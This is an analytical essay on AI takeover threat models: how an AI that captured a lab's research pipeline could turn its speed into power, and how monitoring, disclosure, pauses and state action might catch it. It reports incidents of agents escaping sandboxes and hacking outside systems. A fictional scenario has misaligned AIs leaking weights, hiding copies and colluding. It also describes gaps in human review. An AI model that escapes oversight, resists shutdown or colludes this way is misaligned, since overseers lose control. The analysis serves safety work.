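Fast research gives the captor of a pipeline an advantage only if others fall behind. The size of the gap depends on the pace of progress and on how long others take to reach the captor's current level. Even with a large lead in AI, the captor can dominate others only by turning that lead into power over people, machines or territory, and faster thinking speeds up only some of that work.

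### What three months are worth

Suppose a rival's AI reaches each level of ability three months after the captured company's AI. If both improve at the ordinary pace, the captor's AI is ahead by three months of ordinary progress. If both improve three times as fast, the same three-month lead amounts to nine months of ordinary progress, and at ten times as fast it amounts to two and a half years. In general, a lead of *d* months at a progress multiplier of *m* equals *m* × *d* months of ordinary progress.

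In the earlier toy calculation, rivals stayed at the ordinary pace, so the captor's lead kept growing. If a rival instead follows the same path with a delay of *d*, the lead never exceeds *m* × *d*, where *m* is the captor's speed multiplier. The more closely the rival follows, the larger the multiplier the captor needs to gain a lead worth three years of ordinary progress.

| Rival's delay | Multiplier needed for a three-year lead |
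|---|---|
| 1 month | 36 |
| 3 months | 12 |
| 6 months | 6 |
| 12 months | 3 |

At the twofold pace METR estimated for Anthropic, the rival would have to be a year and a half behind. Full automation could produce much larger leads. Forethought's model gave a 41% chance of more than three years' progress within four months, and a 12% chance of more than ten years' progress. If a rival follows the same path four months behind, the gap has the same chances of exceeding three and ten years' progress at some point.

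The multiplier would change along the way, so the gap at any moment is whatever the leader has achieved over the last *d* months:

$$\text{gap}(t) = \int_{t-d}^{t} m(s)\,ds$$

The gap in progress between the leader and a follower *d* months behind widens while the leader is moving faster than it was *d* months ago, and narrows while the leader is moving more slowly. In the made-up example below, the follower is three months behind. Progress is measured in months of research at the ordinary pace, counted from the level at which the leader began to speed up.

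| Quarter | Leader's multiplier | Leader's total progress | Follower's total progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 48 | 18 | 30 |
| 4 | 6 | 66 | 48 | 18 |
| 5 | 3 | 75 | 66 | 9 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 76.5 | 75 | 1.5 |

The gap grows fivefold in the first three quarters, then almost closes as the leader nears the software ceiling, as it did in the earlier example with *r* at 2.

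The rival's AI stays three months behind the captor's, whether the multiplier is two or ten. So a faster takeoff makes the captor's AI much stronger than the rival's, but it doesn't give the captor any more time to use a particular ability before the rival has it too. That may not matter if the captor only needs two weeks of superior hacking, but it matters a great deal if the captor needs to build a new factory.

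### How others catch up

A real follower probably wouldn't go through the same steps at the same speed as the leader. With fewer chips, it would take longer over each step and fall further behind, but it could also skip steps by copying the leader's work.

Theft is the most direct way to copy the leader. In the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a Chinese company more than six months behind the frontier closes most of the gap in one step by getting the leading American model's weights. But the thief gets only what the leader had on the day of the theft. If the leader is improving at ten times the ordinary pace, then after one month the stolen model is behind by ten months of ordinary progress. The thief also still needs chips to run the model and researchers, human or automated, to improve it.

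Rivals can also learn from a model just by using it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition between the United States and China, accuses Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and of using American models as tools in their own research. Both practices depend on the leader offering its best models to customers. Published research spreads even more easily, but a captor with influence over what gets published could hold back whatever would help rivals most.

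Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, provide the best measurements of how quickly abilities spread. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available and the most recent date when the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. In October 2025, Epoch had found a lag of about three months.

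The four-month figure uses a generous definition of catching up. An open model counted as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of their scores. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the leader's, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

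Other measurements mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects Epoch's own results, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports findings from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Ability measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
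| Cyber, 2026 (AISI) | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
| Cyber, October 2026 (Epoch) | 6–7 months |
| Following furniture assembly in photographs, September 2026 (Epoch) | about 7 months |

Benchmarks probably make open models look closer to closed models than they are. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The newsletter Interconnects objects that standard coding tests give every model the same simple tools, instead of the specialised software that companies train their models to use. It isn't clear whether this favours open or closed models.

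For a captured pipeline, the larger problem is that all these measurements compare released models. If the captor's best model is three months ahead of anything the company has released, people who rely on open models are at least seven months behind it. The lag also might not stay the same in an explosion. To keep up, open-weight developers would have to automate their own research too, with the chips they had. Even if they stayed four months behind, at a multiplier of ten those four months would equal more than three years of ordinary progress.

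AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A captured pipeline would reverse this, because the attacker would have the newest model and defenders only older ones. But older models can still be very useful. Epoch found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. A captor years ahead in general ability might still lose particular contests to defenders whose AI was good enough for the job.

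### Secrecy and revenue

A company can protect its lead by keeping its best models to itself. Stix and colleagues expect companies to cut back on outside releases to gain a competitive advantage, and think a growing number of advanced systems may never leave the company that built them. Rivals can't distil a model they can't use, and they may not know how far behind they are.

But a company that sells nothing needs someone else to pay for its chips. In the AI Futures scenario, some executives want to save their computing power for research, while others argue that they need the revenue from a release to keep building data centres. The second group wins, but only 13% of the world's AI computing power is serving outside users by the end of the year, so the companies get most of the benefit of both policies.

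Cunningham and colleagues add the economic loop, in which revenue from better models pays for more chips and data, to their model of AI progress. The loop can work for one company even if AI has little effect on the wider economy, since a single firm can buy more chips without moving their price much. With the economic loop included, progress keeps accelerating if

$$\underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}}_{\text{better research}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D})}_{\text{more training compute and data}}+\underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(\varepsilon_{\dot A,E}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,K})}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}}_{\text{more chips for research}}>1$$

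Each ε is an elasticity. For example, ε with subscript *Y*, *C* is the percentage rise in revenue *Y* from a 1% rise in capability *C*. As before, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and the dotted *A* is the rate at which it improves. *T* is training compute, *D* is data, *E* is experimental compute and *K* is the compute that runs AI researchers.

The first term is the software loop, which came to about 0.6 in the earlier calibration, too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues leave the other two terms for future work, but their figures allow a crude estimate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue roughly triples each year. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 on Epoch's index in April 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 a year later. If better models caused all the growth in revenue, each point raised revenue by about 9%. The second term is then about 0.6 if we leave out data.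 If compute accounts for two thirds of research spending, the third term is about 0.4.

The total is 1.6, well above the threshold of 1. It stays above 1 as long as better models caused at least about two fifths of the revenue growth. So the economic loop could plausibly sustain an acceleration that software alone can't.

The calculation generously assumes that spending on chips and data rises in proportion to revenue, whereas AI companies have so far paid for most of their expansion with investors' money. It also assumes that the chips are available to buy. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out, but that demand for running AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them. When every company wants more chips at once, some of the extra revenue goes to higher prices rather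 than more chips.

A total of 1.6 also doesn't measure how long each pass through the loop takes. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate the software loop first partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Revenue would hardly affect who was ahead in an explosion that lasted a few months, but over several years it could matter more than anything else. The captor would then benefit most by steering a company that stayed popular with its customers.

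### Can a lead become permanent?

In May 2026, Anthropic made an unusually strong claim about early advantages. It argued that companies with more chips can run more experiments and so discover better algorithms, and that this effect will grow as AI does more of the research. In its view, a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead". It thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028.

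At a multiplier of three, such a lead would equal three to six years of ordinary progress, by the arithmetic above. The difference in chips is large. Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Those figures also cast doubt on the claim. If more chips reliably produced a durable lead, American companies should already be far ahead, yet Anthropic puts their current lead at only "at least several months". Its explanation is that Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent computing power abroad and distil American models. If that is right, a durable lead depends on stopping all three, and rivals have strong reasons to keep trying. Anthropic also describes the competition as ongoing, with no finish line, which falls short of claiming that anyone would gain a decisive advantage.

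Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells AI models, and the policies it recommends would limit its Chinese competitors' access to chips, restrict the copying of its products and promote American AI abroad. The argument could still be right, and independent economists describe much the same feedback. But Anthropic's interest is a reason to look for outside evidence on the steps that favour its conclusion, especially the assumption that a lead would compound faster than the leader's advances spread to competitors.

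The claim is also about countries, while a captor starts with one company. That company's closest American rivals can buy the same chips and hire from the same pool of researchers. A durable American lead over China would not stop a second American company from following three months behind.

### Better at research, or better at everything?

AI research can accelerate without AI improving as quickly at anything else, so a lead in research may not bring an equal lead in general ability. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back into research for it to accelerate. An AI might keep getting better at making training efficient while remaining mediocre at running a business or negotiating a treaty.

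Let *N* be the strength of the research loop, counting only narrow capabilities. Algorithms keep accelerating if *N* is above 1. For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, they also have to keep benefiting from better algorithms:

$$N+\frac{d\log \varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d\log A}>1$$

Here *C*₂ is broad capability, and the added term measures how responsive it remains to better algorithms as the algorithms improve. If its responsiveness stays constant, the term is zero and both kinds of capability accelerate together. Suppose instead that *N* is 1.2, but each 1% improvement in the algorithms makes broad capability 0.3% less responsive to the next one. The sum is then 0.9, so algorithmic progress speeds up while broad progress slows down, and a chart of research speed would be very misleading about the captor's power.

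This could happen if the broad abilities lack suitable training data. AI can practise writing fast code millions of times because the results are easy to check, but no program can quickly check whether a ten-year industrial strategy was wise. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, even though benchmark scores rose enormously in that time.

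Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the division between narrow and broad isn't clean. They expect easily checked tasks to include much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research. Breaking into computers is probably also easy to check, since an attempt usually either works or doesn't. The captor might therefore progress fastest in one of the fields that most threaten other people, even if its AI stayed poor at most jobs.

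Narrow progress could also turn into broad progress. An AI that was only trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that lets models learn from very few examples and keep learning while they work. Such a model could learn to negotiate without millions of practice negotiations. A captor with a lead in narrow research would have an unusually good chance of finding this kind of algorithm first, but nobody knows whether one is close or even exists.

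Even a small technical lead could matter a great deal if it crossed an important threshold. Cunningham and colleagues warn that modest gaps in technical skill between companies could create large gaps in power. Anthropic reports that after Firefox's developers got access to Claude Mythos Preview, they fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model would have had many ways to break in. But this kind of advantage shrinks as defenders fix the weaknesses that attackers could exploit.

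### Factories, laboratories and armies

Much physical work will be slower than software development. A new factory needs buildings, machines and a power supply, and an experiment on living cells takes as long as the cells take to grow. AI can choose better experiments and find faster designs, but a captor who needed a year of construction would either rely on year-old AI or have to keep revising a year of highly visible building work.

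In the AI Futures scenario, three very advanced AIs want to replace most of the world's AI chips with a new kind that they all trust. AI progress is extremely fast by then, but they estimate that making enough chips will take nearly a year because the software explosion has not yet led to an industrial one. In that time, a rival three months behind could develop several generations of AI.

Anthropic and its critics disagree about how quickly armed forces can benefit from a better AI model. Anthropic argues that when a new model is better at finding vulnerabilities or coordinating drones, a government could deploy it in "weeks, not years". ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* replies that electricity took decades to transform armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. It adds that organisations have to change how they work before a new technology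 helps them much, as even OpenAI did when it built a software product without any hand-written code.

Both could be right about different things. An army that already has thousands of drones could quickly install better software on them, while an army without drones would have to build them, train people to maintain them and work out what to use them for. The history of electricity is weaker evidence if AI can help organisations redesign themselves to adopt it, and ChinAI concedes that self-improving AI might spread faster than earlier technologies. A captor's practical advantage would come from taking over existing equipment.

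This is why accounts of AI takeover rely heavily on methods that need little new construction. The captor could break into computer systems, persuade people who already hold power, or gain control of other AI systems. Each method would let it use factories, weapons and institutions that others spent decades building.

Cyber operations come closest to running at software speed. But someone who controls a computer network doesn't necessarily control what is attached to it, since the owners can disconnect machines and use manual procedures. In the AI Futures scenario, the misaligned AIs put backdoors in a lot of military software but never get into any country's nuclear command systems.

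Persuasion needs no equipment either, but the people the captor persuades still have to act, often through committees, elections or chains of command. Persuasion therefore works best where one person can make major decisions alone. An AI that steers a company's main project would be well placed to persuade the company's staff, who already ask it for advice.

Control of other AI systems could give the captor the most power for the least effort. If companies and governments had handed much of their work to AI, whoever directed those AIs could use everything connected to them. This route gets easier as AI spreads through the economy, which takes time. A very fast takeoff might leave the captor with a highly capable model but few automated institutions to take over. In a slower takeoff, there would be more to capture but also more people in a position to resist.

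### When several advanced AIs want different things

The captor's strongest rivals may be other AIs. In the AI Futures scenario, the leading American company, OpenBrain, is only a month ahead of two competitors in 2027. Its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned and steers the company's research so that its successors will share its goals. When staff become suspicious, Agent-4 secretly lets Chinese hackers take its weights. In China it finds Deep-1, another misaligned model, which already writes the training code and chooses the experiments at its own company. Neither trusts the other, but each expects to lose to the Americans if it acts alone, so they combine.

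Here the leak helps the captor, contrary to the assumption in the lead arithmetic that a leak helps the captor's rivals. OpenBrain loses its lead, while Agent-4 gains chips and an ally in a second captured pipeline. Both companies later shut Agent-4 down, but it has hidden copies of itself elsewhere and releases its weights to everyone. More than a dozen governments start using it because they fear American dominance. A misaligned model that can preserve its goals in every copy might want to spread as widely as possible, even though this would end any one company's advantage.

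It still doesn't win. By December, Agent-4 and Deep-2, the improved version of Deep-1, put their chance of taking over the world at 10%. The American government has merged its leading companies around a third model, Elara-3, which really does share its developers' goals. The merged company has more chips, so Elara-3 is about to leave the others behind. Agent-4 and Deep-2 bargain while they can still threaten people. The AIs secretly agree to divide space between them, with a quarter going to Elara-3 on behalf of the United States and its allies.

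The main author concludes from the story that an aligned AI has people and the truth on its side, and that the truth is easier to defend than a lie. A misaligned AI can do harm that an aligned one would refuse to do, and it doesn't have to ask permission, so its prospects are best in fields where attacking is easier than defending. More companies at the frontier raise the chance that at least one builds an aligned model, but also the chance that at least one builds a dangerous one.

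A story can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but not that it is likely. The main author admits being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, and the humans in the story would be in far more trouble without Elara-3. Kokotajlo, who leads the team, finds the pattern of events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he says similar things often happen in the team's role-playing exercises.

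The logic of the bargaining between Agent-4 and Deep-2 seems more robust than the story's plot. Each AI would break their agreement if it became able to win alone. Fast progress makes such agreements fragile, because whoever is ahead next month might no longer need a partner. In the story, the AIs get around this by designing a new AI to enforce their agreement, and they have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power while they wait for the chips it will run on.

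## Would people notice in time, and could they act?

A captor's lead in AI research is useful only until somebody interrupts it. The response time is the time it takes for a sign of the capture to appear, for somebody to see it, for people to work out what it means, and for somebody with enough authority to make a decision that works. Better AI could greatly shorten some of these stages.

| Part of the response | What AI could shorten | What would probably stay slow |
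|---|---|---|
| A sign appears | Software can continuously compare chip use with approved work | A steered project may produce nothing odd for a long time |
| Somebody sees it | AI monitors can read records within minutes | People have time to look at very few of them |
| People understand it | AI can search old records and reconstruct events | Experts have to agree, and organisations have to compare what they know |
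| An effective decision follows | Software can stop a single run automatically | Boards, ministers, courts and foreign governments have to meet |

The most obvious signs are chip use that no approved project explains and jumps in ability that no research plan accounts for. *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions* mentions an agent called ROME that diverted chips during training to mine cryptocurrency. A hidden side project might also leave unexplained chip use, but steering the main project probably wouldn't.

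### How much people see

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that human safety reviewers see less than 0.01% of what agents do inside the leading companies. For OpenAI, they infer 0.001% to 0.01% from what the company has published about its coding agents. For Anthropic, they estimate at most 0.0001%, or one in a million. The company's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of agents' sessions) a week, which is one or two in every thousand, so the agents must produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People review about 50 of them.

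Anthropic's figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform and count only dedicated safety review. Researchers also see some of what their own agents do when they read results or answer questions. The percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing how well the monitors select transcripts. Reading 50 could be plenty if the monitors reliably pick out the most worrying ones, but reading 50,000 others wouldn't make up for missing those.

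Apollo has tested monitors at both companies by planting misbehaviour in real transcripts, but nobody has published a similar test of the human reviewers. Anthropic says it didn't extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws throughout the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. American airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. Such tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform by a little, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

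Review also takes time. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week, but if research moved at ten times the ordinary pace, ten weeks of progress could happen in that time. Pistillo and colleagues add that if an incident produced 5,000 flags, people who review 50 a week would need years to clear them. This example slightly overstates the problem, because Anthropic's monitors already raise 100,000 flags a week and other AI agents sift them first, so another 5,000 would add only 5%. But a sudden rise in serious flags could overwhelm a small team.

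Automated detection is already quick. According to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, OpenAI's monitor reviews tens of millions of coding-agent sessions and flags misbehaviour within 30 minutes. In a September incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot that should have been off limits. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

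### The attack on Hugging Face

People can also see a sign promptly and fail to understand it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when agents in the tests escaped their isolated environment to look for the answers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the break-in took place on July 11–13, and that it discovered its own agents were probably responsible on July 20, nine days after the break-in began. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives the same discovery date.

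Signs had appeared much earlier. Around May 26, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed unauthorized internet access. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After a second alert on July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' access, but incident leaders didn't grasp the message board's significance. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents were on the public internet the next day.

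OpenAI made the discovery 23 days after the June alert and about eight weeks after the sighting in May. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Staff at the two companies didn't realise they were probably investigating the same incident until July 20, when they compared the credentials they had found.

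OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to more of its training and testing. It says the system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI missed the signs at the time and is judging in hindsight, but the claim is plausible. An AI monitor can check every test for the same worrying pattern, whereas in July the relevant facts were scattered among several teams.

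### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent's break-in went unnoticed for much longer. The agent was supposed to research medical spending. It got into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI notified the government 83 days after the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses Australian time throughout, which puts the break-in on June 19 and the notice on September 10. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives the US date for the break-in, June 18, and the Australian date for the notice, so its dates are 84 days apart.

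Information Age's timeline, based on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament, shows how long each step took. OpenAI found the incident while searching back through billions of agent runs, and its security team had recorded it by August 12, 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, and did so in an email sent at 2.42 in the morning to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff read it the following afternoon, a Friday, began checking it on Monday, and took the portal offline on Tuesday evening. The prime minister's office heard about it that Saturday, nine days after the email.

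A good AI monitor could perhaps have cut the first 54 days to minutes, but it would have done less to shorten the other delays. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. He promised that in future OpenAI would notify people immediately, even with partial information, a policy change that needs no new technology. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the break-in might never have come to light without the email, so the government depended on OpenAI to tell it what had happened.

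### What the delays would cost in a fast takeoff

The table multiplies each delay by the progress multiplier.

| Delay | Progress at the ordinary pace | At 3 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside chatbot: from the agent's action to the end of the run | 2.8 hours | 8 hours | 28 hours |
| Hugging Face: from the start of the break-in to the discovery of its source | 9 days | 27 days | 3 months |
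| Hugging Face: from the June alert to the same discovery | 23 days | 10 weeks | 7.6 months |
| Medicare: from the break-in to OpenAI's email | 83 days | 8 months | 2.3 years |
| Medicare: from the email to taking the portal offline | 5.6 days | 17 days | 8 weeks |

In the earlier toy calculation, a captor running at ten times the ordinary pace needed four months to get three years ahead of rivals who hadn't sped up. A nine-day delay would use up about 7% of that time, and an 83-day delay about two-thirds of it.

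These agents had exceeded their bounds, but none had captured a pipeline. They were trying to complete particular tasks, and OpenAI could still stop them once it understood what they were doing. A captor would have more reason to avoid attention, and it might influence the people and systems meant to detect it. But companies have improved their monitoring since the summer.

The incidents are also a biased sample, because they include only those that somebody eventually noticed. In October, OpenAI was still reviewing agents' tests dating back to November 2025, using about 7,000 chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By then it had notified over 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

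### What companies have to disclose

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) compares three sets of rules that apply to models a company uses internally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, have nearly the same text. Both require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it. Developers must also report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. The European Union's Code of Practice applies only to companies that sign it, and requires them to describe how they use each model to develop, oversee or test other models.

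SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European code allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity. At ten times the ordinary pace, five months of progress would happen in 15 days, and two and a half years of progress would happen in the three months between risk reports. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. This would suit a fast takeoff better than a fixed schedule, because reports would come more often as progress sped up.

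Outsiders can learn little from any of this about how far a company has handed its research to agents. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how much computing power agents can allocate without approval, which lines of research agents lead from end to end, and how long people take to fix a flagged problem. The computing power figure would be the most useful for finding a hidden side project, but the list of agent-led research would be more likely to reveal a captor steering the main project.

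AI companies' voluntary disclosure of serious incidents has been patchy. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as saying that OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting them and was not the only company without one. Australia is considering making such reports mandatory for incidents that affect cybersecurity, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this.

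### What outside evaluators would add

An outside evaluator working inside a company could see its unreleased models, chip records and incidents long before the public did, and might interpret them differently. OpenAI's responders expected strange behaviour from a hacking test, which may be why they let it continue. An outsider might have been more inclined to ask why the agents were leaving each other messages.

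After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them later joined the attack. The report was very useful in explaining what the responders had failed to understand, but it came out six weeks after the attack ended. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at July 7 to 13. That period excluded the alerts of June 27 and July 5, though METR thanked OpenAI for sharing broader data.

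METR's assessment of Anthropic came closer to what an embedded evaluator would do. But according to Pistillo and colleagues, a planned check on how much computing power Anthropic used for safety dropped out of the scope partway through. An evaluator who can't verify how a company uses its chips is unlikely to find a hidden side project. The assessment also took eleven weeks, in which research moving at ten times the ordinary pace would make about two years of progress. Permanent evaluators wouldn't have to start from nothing each time. But Anthropic has roughly 30,000 agents at work at any moment, so a few evaluators would need AI to help them decide what to read, as the company's own reviewers do.

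### Pausing the work

The developer can usually act sooner than anyone else. On July 20, OpenAI blocked the hacking test and removed the administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 23, it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On July 29, it shut down one more version it had since found. OpenAI needed nine days to find every running version, even with people from every department working on the problem.

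Longer pauses followed. In August, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in part of the training that prepares its newest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until near the end of the month. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after the incident with the outside chatbot, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

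Companies will evidently interrupt valuable work for safety, at least for a few weeks. But the faster the takeoff, the more progress they would lose with each pause. At ten times the ordinary pace, a company that stopped for two weeks would lose nearly five months of ordinary progress, and its rivals might not stop. A pause also has to cover everything the captor directs, or the chips will go to other work, as most did after OpenAI restricted its Astra-class models.

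OpenAI has tried to shorten the time it takes to decide. For the most serious alerts, it now pages staff at any hour and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they don't have to understand a problem fully before acting on it. It is also building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers. The 30-minute rule should work well for a single suspicious run, but executives seem very unlikely to halt a whole research programme because staff couldn't rule out a problem in that time.

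### Withholding a model or going back to an old one

Withholding a model from the public can prevent outsiders from misusing it, but does little about a capture of the research pipeline. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and decided against a general release because of the model's hacking abilities. If a company with a captured pipeline made a similar decision, the captor would still have the model's help, while outsiders would have less chance to examine it. To weaken the captor, the company would have to withhold the model from its own researchers and agents.

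Returning to an earlier model would be more effective, if that model predates the capture. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which each generation of agents passes its misalignment on to the next. In that case, the company would have to go back past every affected generation, perhaps without knowing when the trouble began. If the capture had lasted 83 days at ten times the ordinary pace, going back would lose 2.3 years of progress at the ordinary pace. Executives under competitive pressure would have a strong reason to look for a newer model they could persuade themselves was safe.

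An old model might also inherit compromised systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how, in a separate test on July 19, another OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to gain administrator access. Replacing the earlier agents' model wouldn't have removed that material. After a capture, the company would also have to check the code, data and accounts that the captor had touched, and agents would probably have written most of the code.

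### Orders from a government

A company that doesn't know it has a captor has no particular reason to stop, so a government might have to step in. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn of "adaptation lag", in which safety measures and government oversight fall behind rapidly improving AI. They recommend that developers have tools to detect agents seriously misusing computing power, and quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from faster research. They also think governments might need new legal powers to intervene in time.

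The FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers to the US secretary of commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give them to the secretary of homeland security. Both are bills introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, and neither has become law. California's and New York's rules on internal use mostly concern plans and reports.

Officials who already had the legal power to act would save months of legislating, but they would still have to believe there was an emergency, probably on evidence from the company itself, and be willing to use the power. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't. Other governments would have fewer options. Australia could take its own portal offline, but it had to ask OpenAI what the agent had been doing.

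### Sabotage by rival states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that if one state tries to dominate the others with AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. They propose a form of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and modelled on the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. If every state expects to be sabotaged, none should try.

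Hendrycks and colleagues see fully autonomous AI research as the main danger, even if it made progress only ten times as fast. If the state running it kept control, it might gain overwhelming power over its rivals. If the state lost control, the AI might threaten everyone. A rival would have a reason to intervene in either case. It would begin with espionage, then secretly interfere with training. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on the computers or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that data centres above ground are very hard to defend, and that building them underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction.

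An attack on the power supply would disrupt a captured pipeline whether or not the company knew about the captor. But the threat of an attack can't deter a government from allowing a capture it doesn't know about. At most, the threat could discourage the government from letting companies automate their research so quickly. It might have no effect on the captor either, especially if the captor had copies of itself elsewhere.

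A rival state would also need time to respond. Its spies would have to find out about the automated research, its analysts would have to agree on what it meant, and its leaders would have to accept some risk of war. Starting with the mildest measures makes escalation less likely but could use up most of a four-month takeoff. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to announce in advance what they would do and to make data centres more transparent. That would help, but their case relies on strategic reasoning and analogies with nuclear weapons, and nobody knows whether AI powers would behave like nuclear powers. A rival would also see little if the captor was running a hidden side project on 2% of one company's chips.

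### Can very fast progress stay hidden?

A tenfold speed-up ought to be much easier to notice than the twofold one METR estimated at Anthropic, because the company's models would gain several years' worth of ability in a few months. In this respect a very fast takeoff is safer than a moderately fast one, since people would have an early and obvious reason to investigate.

However, only people with access to the models could see the jump. Delaney and colleagues point out that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Companies have since released models sooner, though competition may make them more secretive again. If progress were ten times faster, even the six weeks that Mythos Preview spent inside Anthropic would be equivalent to more than a year of ordinary progress.

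Employees would see the jump in research speed, but they would probably take it as a success, since they had been working toward it. They couldn't tell from the speed who was setting the research's direction. A hidden side project wouldn't change the main project's speed.

AI can also help people detect and investigate attacks faster. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reports that Hugging Face called its own AI integral to doing both. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* reports that a Chinese open-weight model helped Hugging Face to shut the attack down, which took two days from the time the company noticed it. OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face stopped the attack without access to the unreleased model that carried out most of it, which is encouraging for defenders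 whose AI is a little behind the attacker's.

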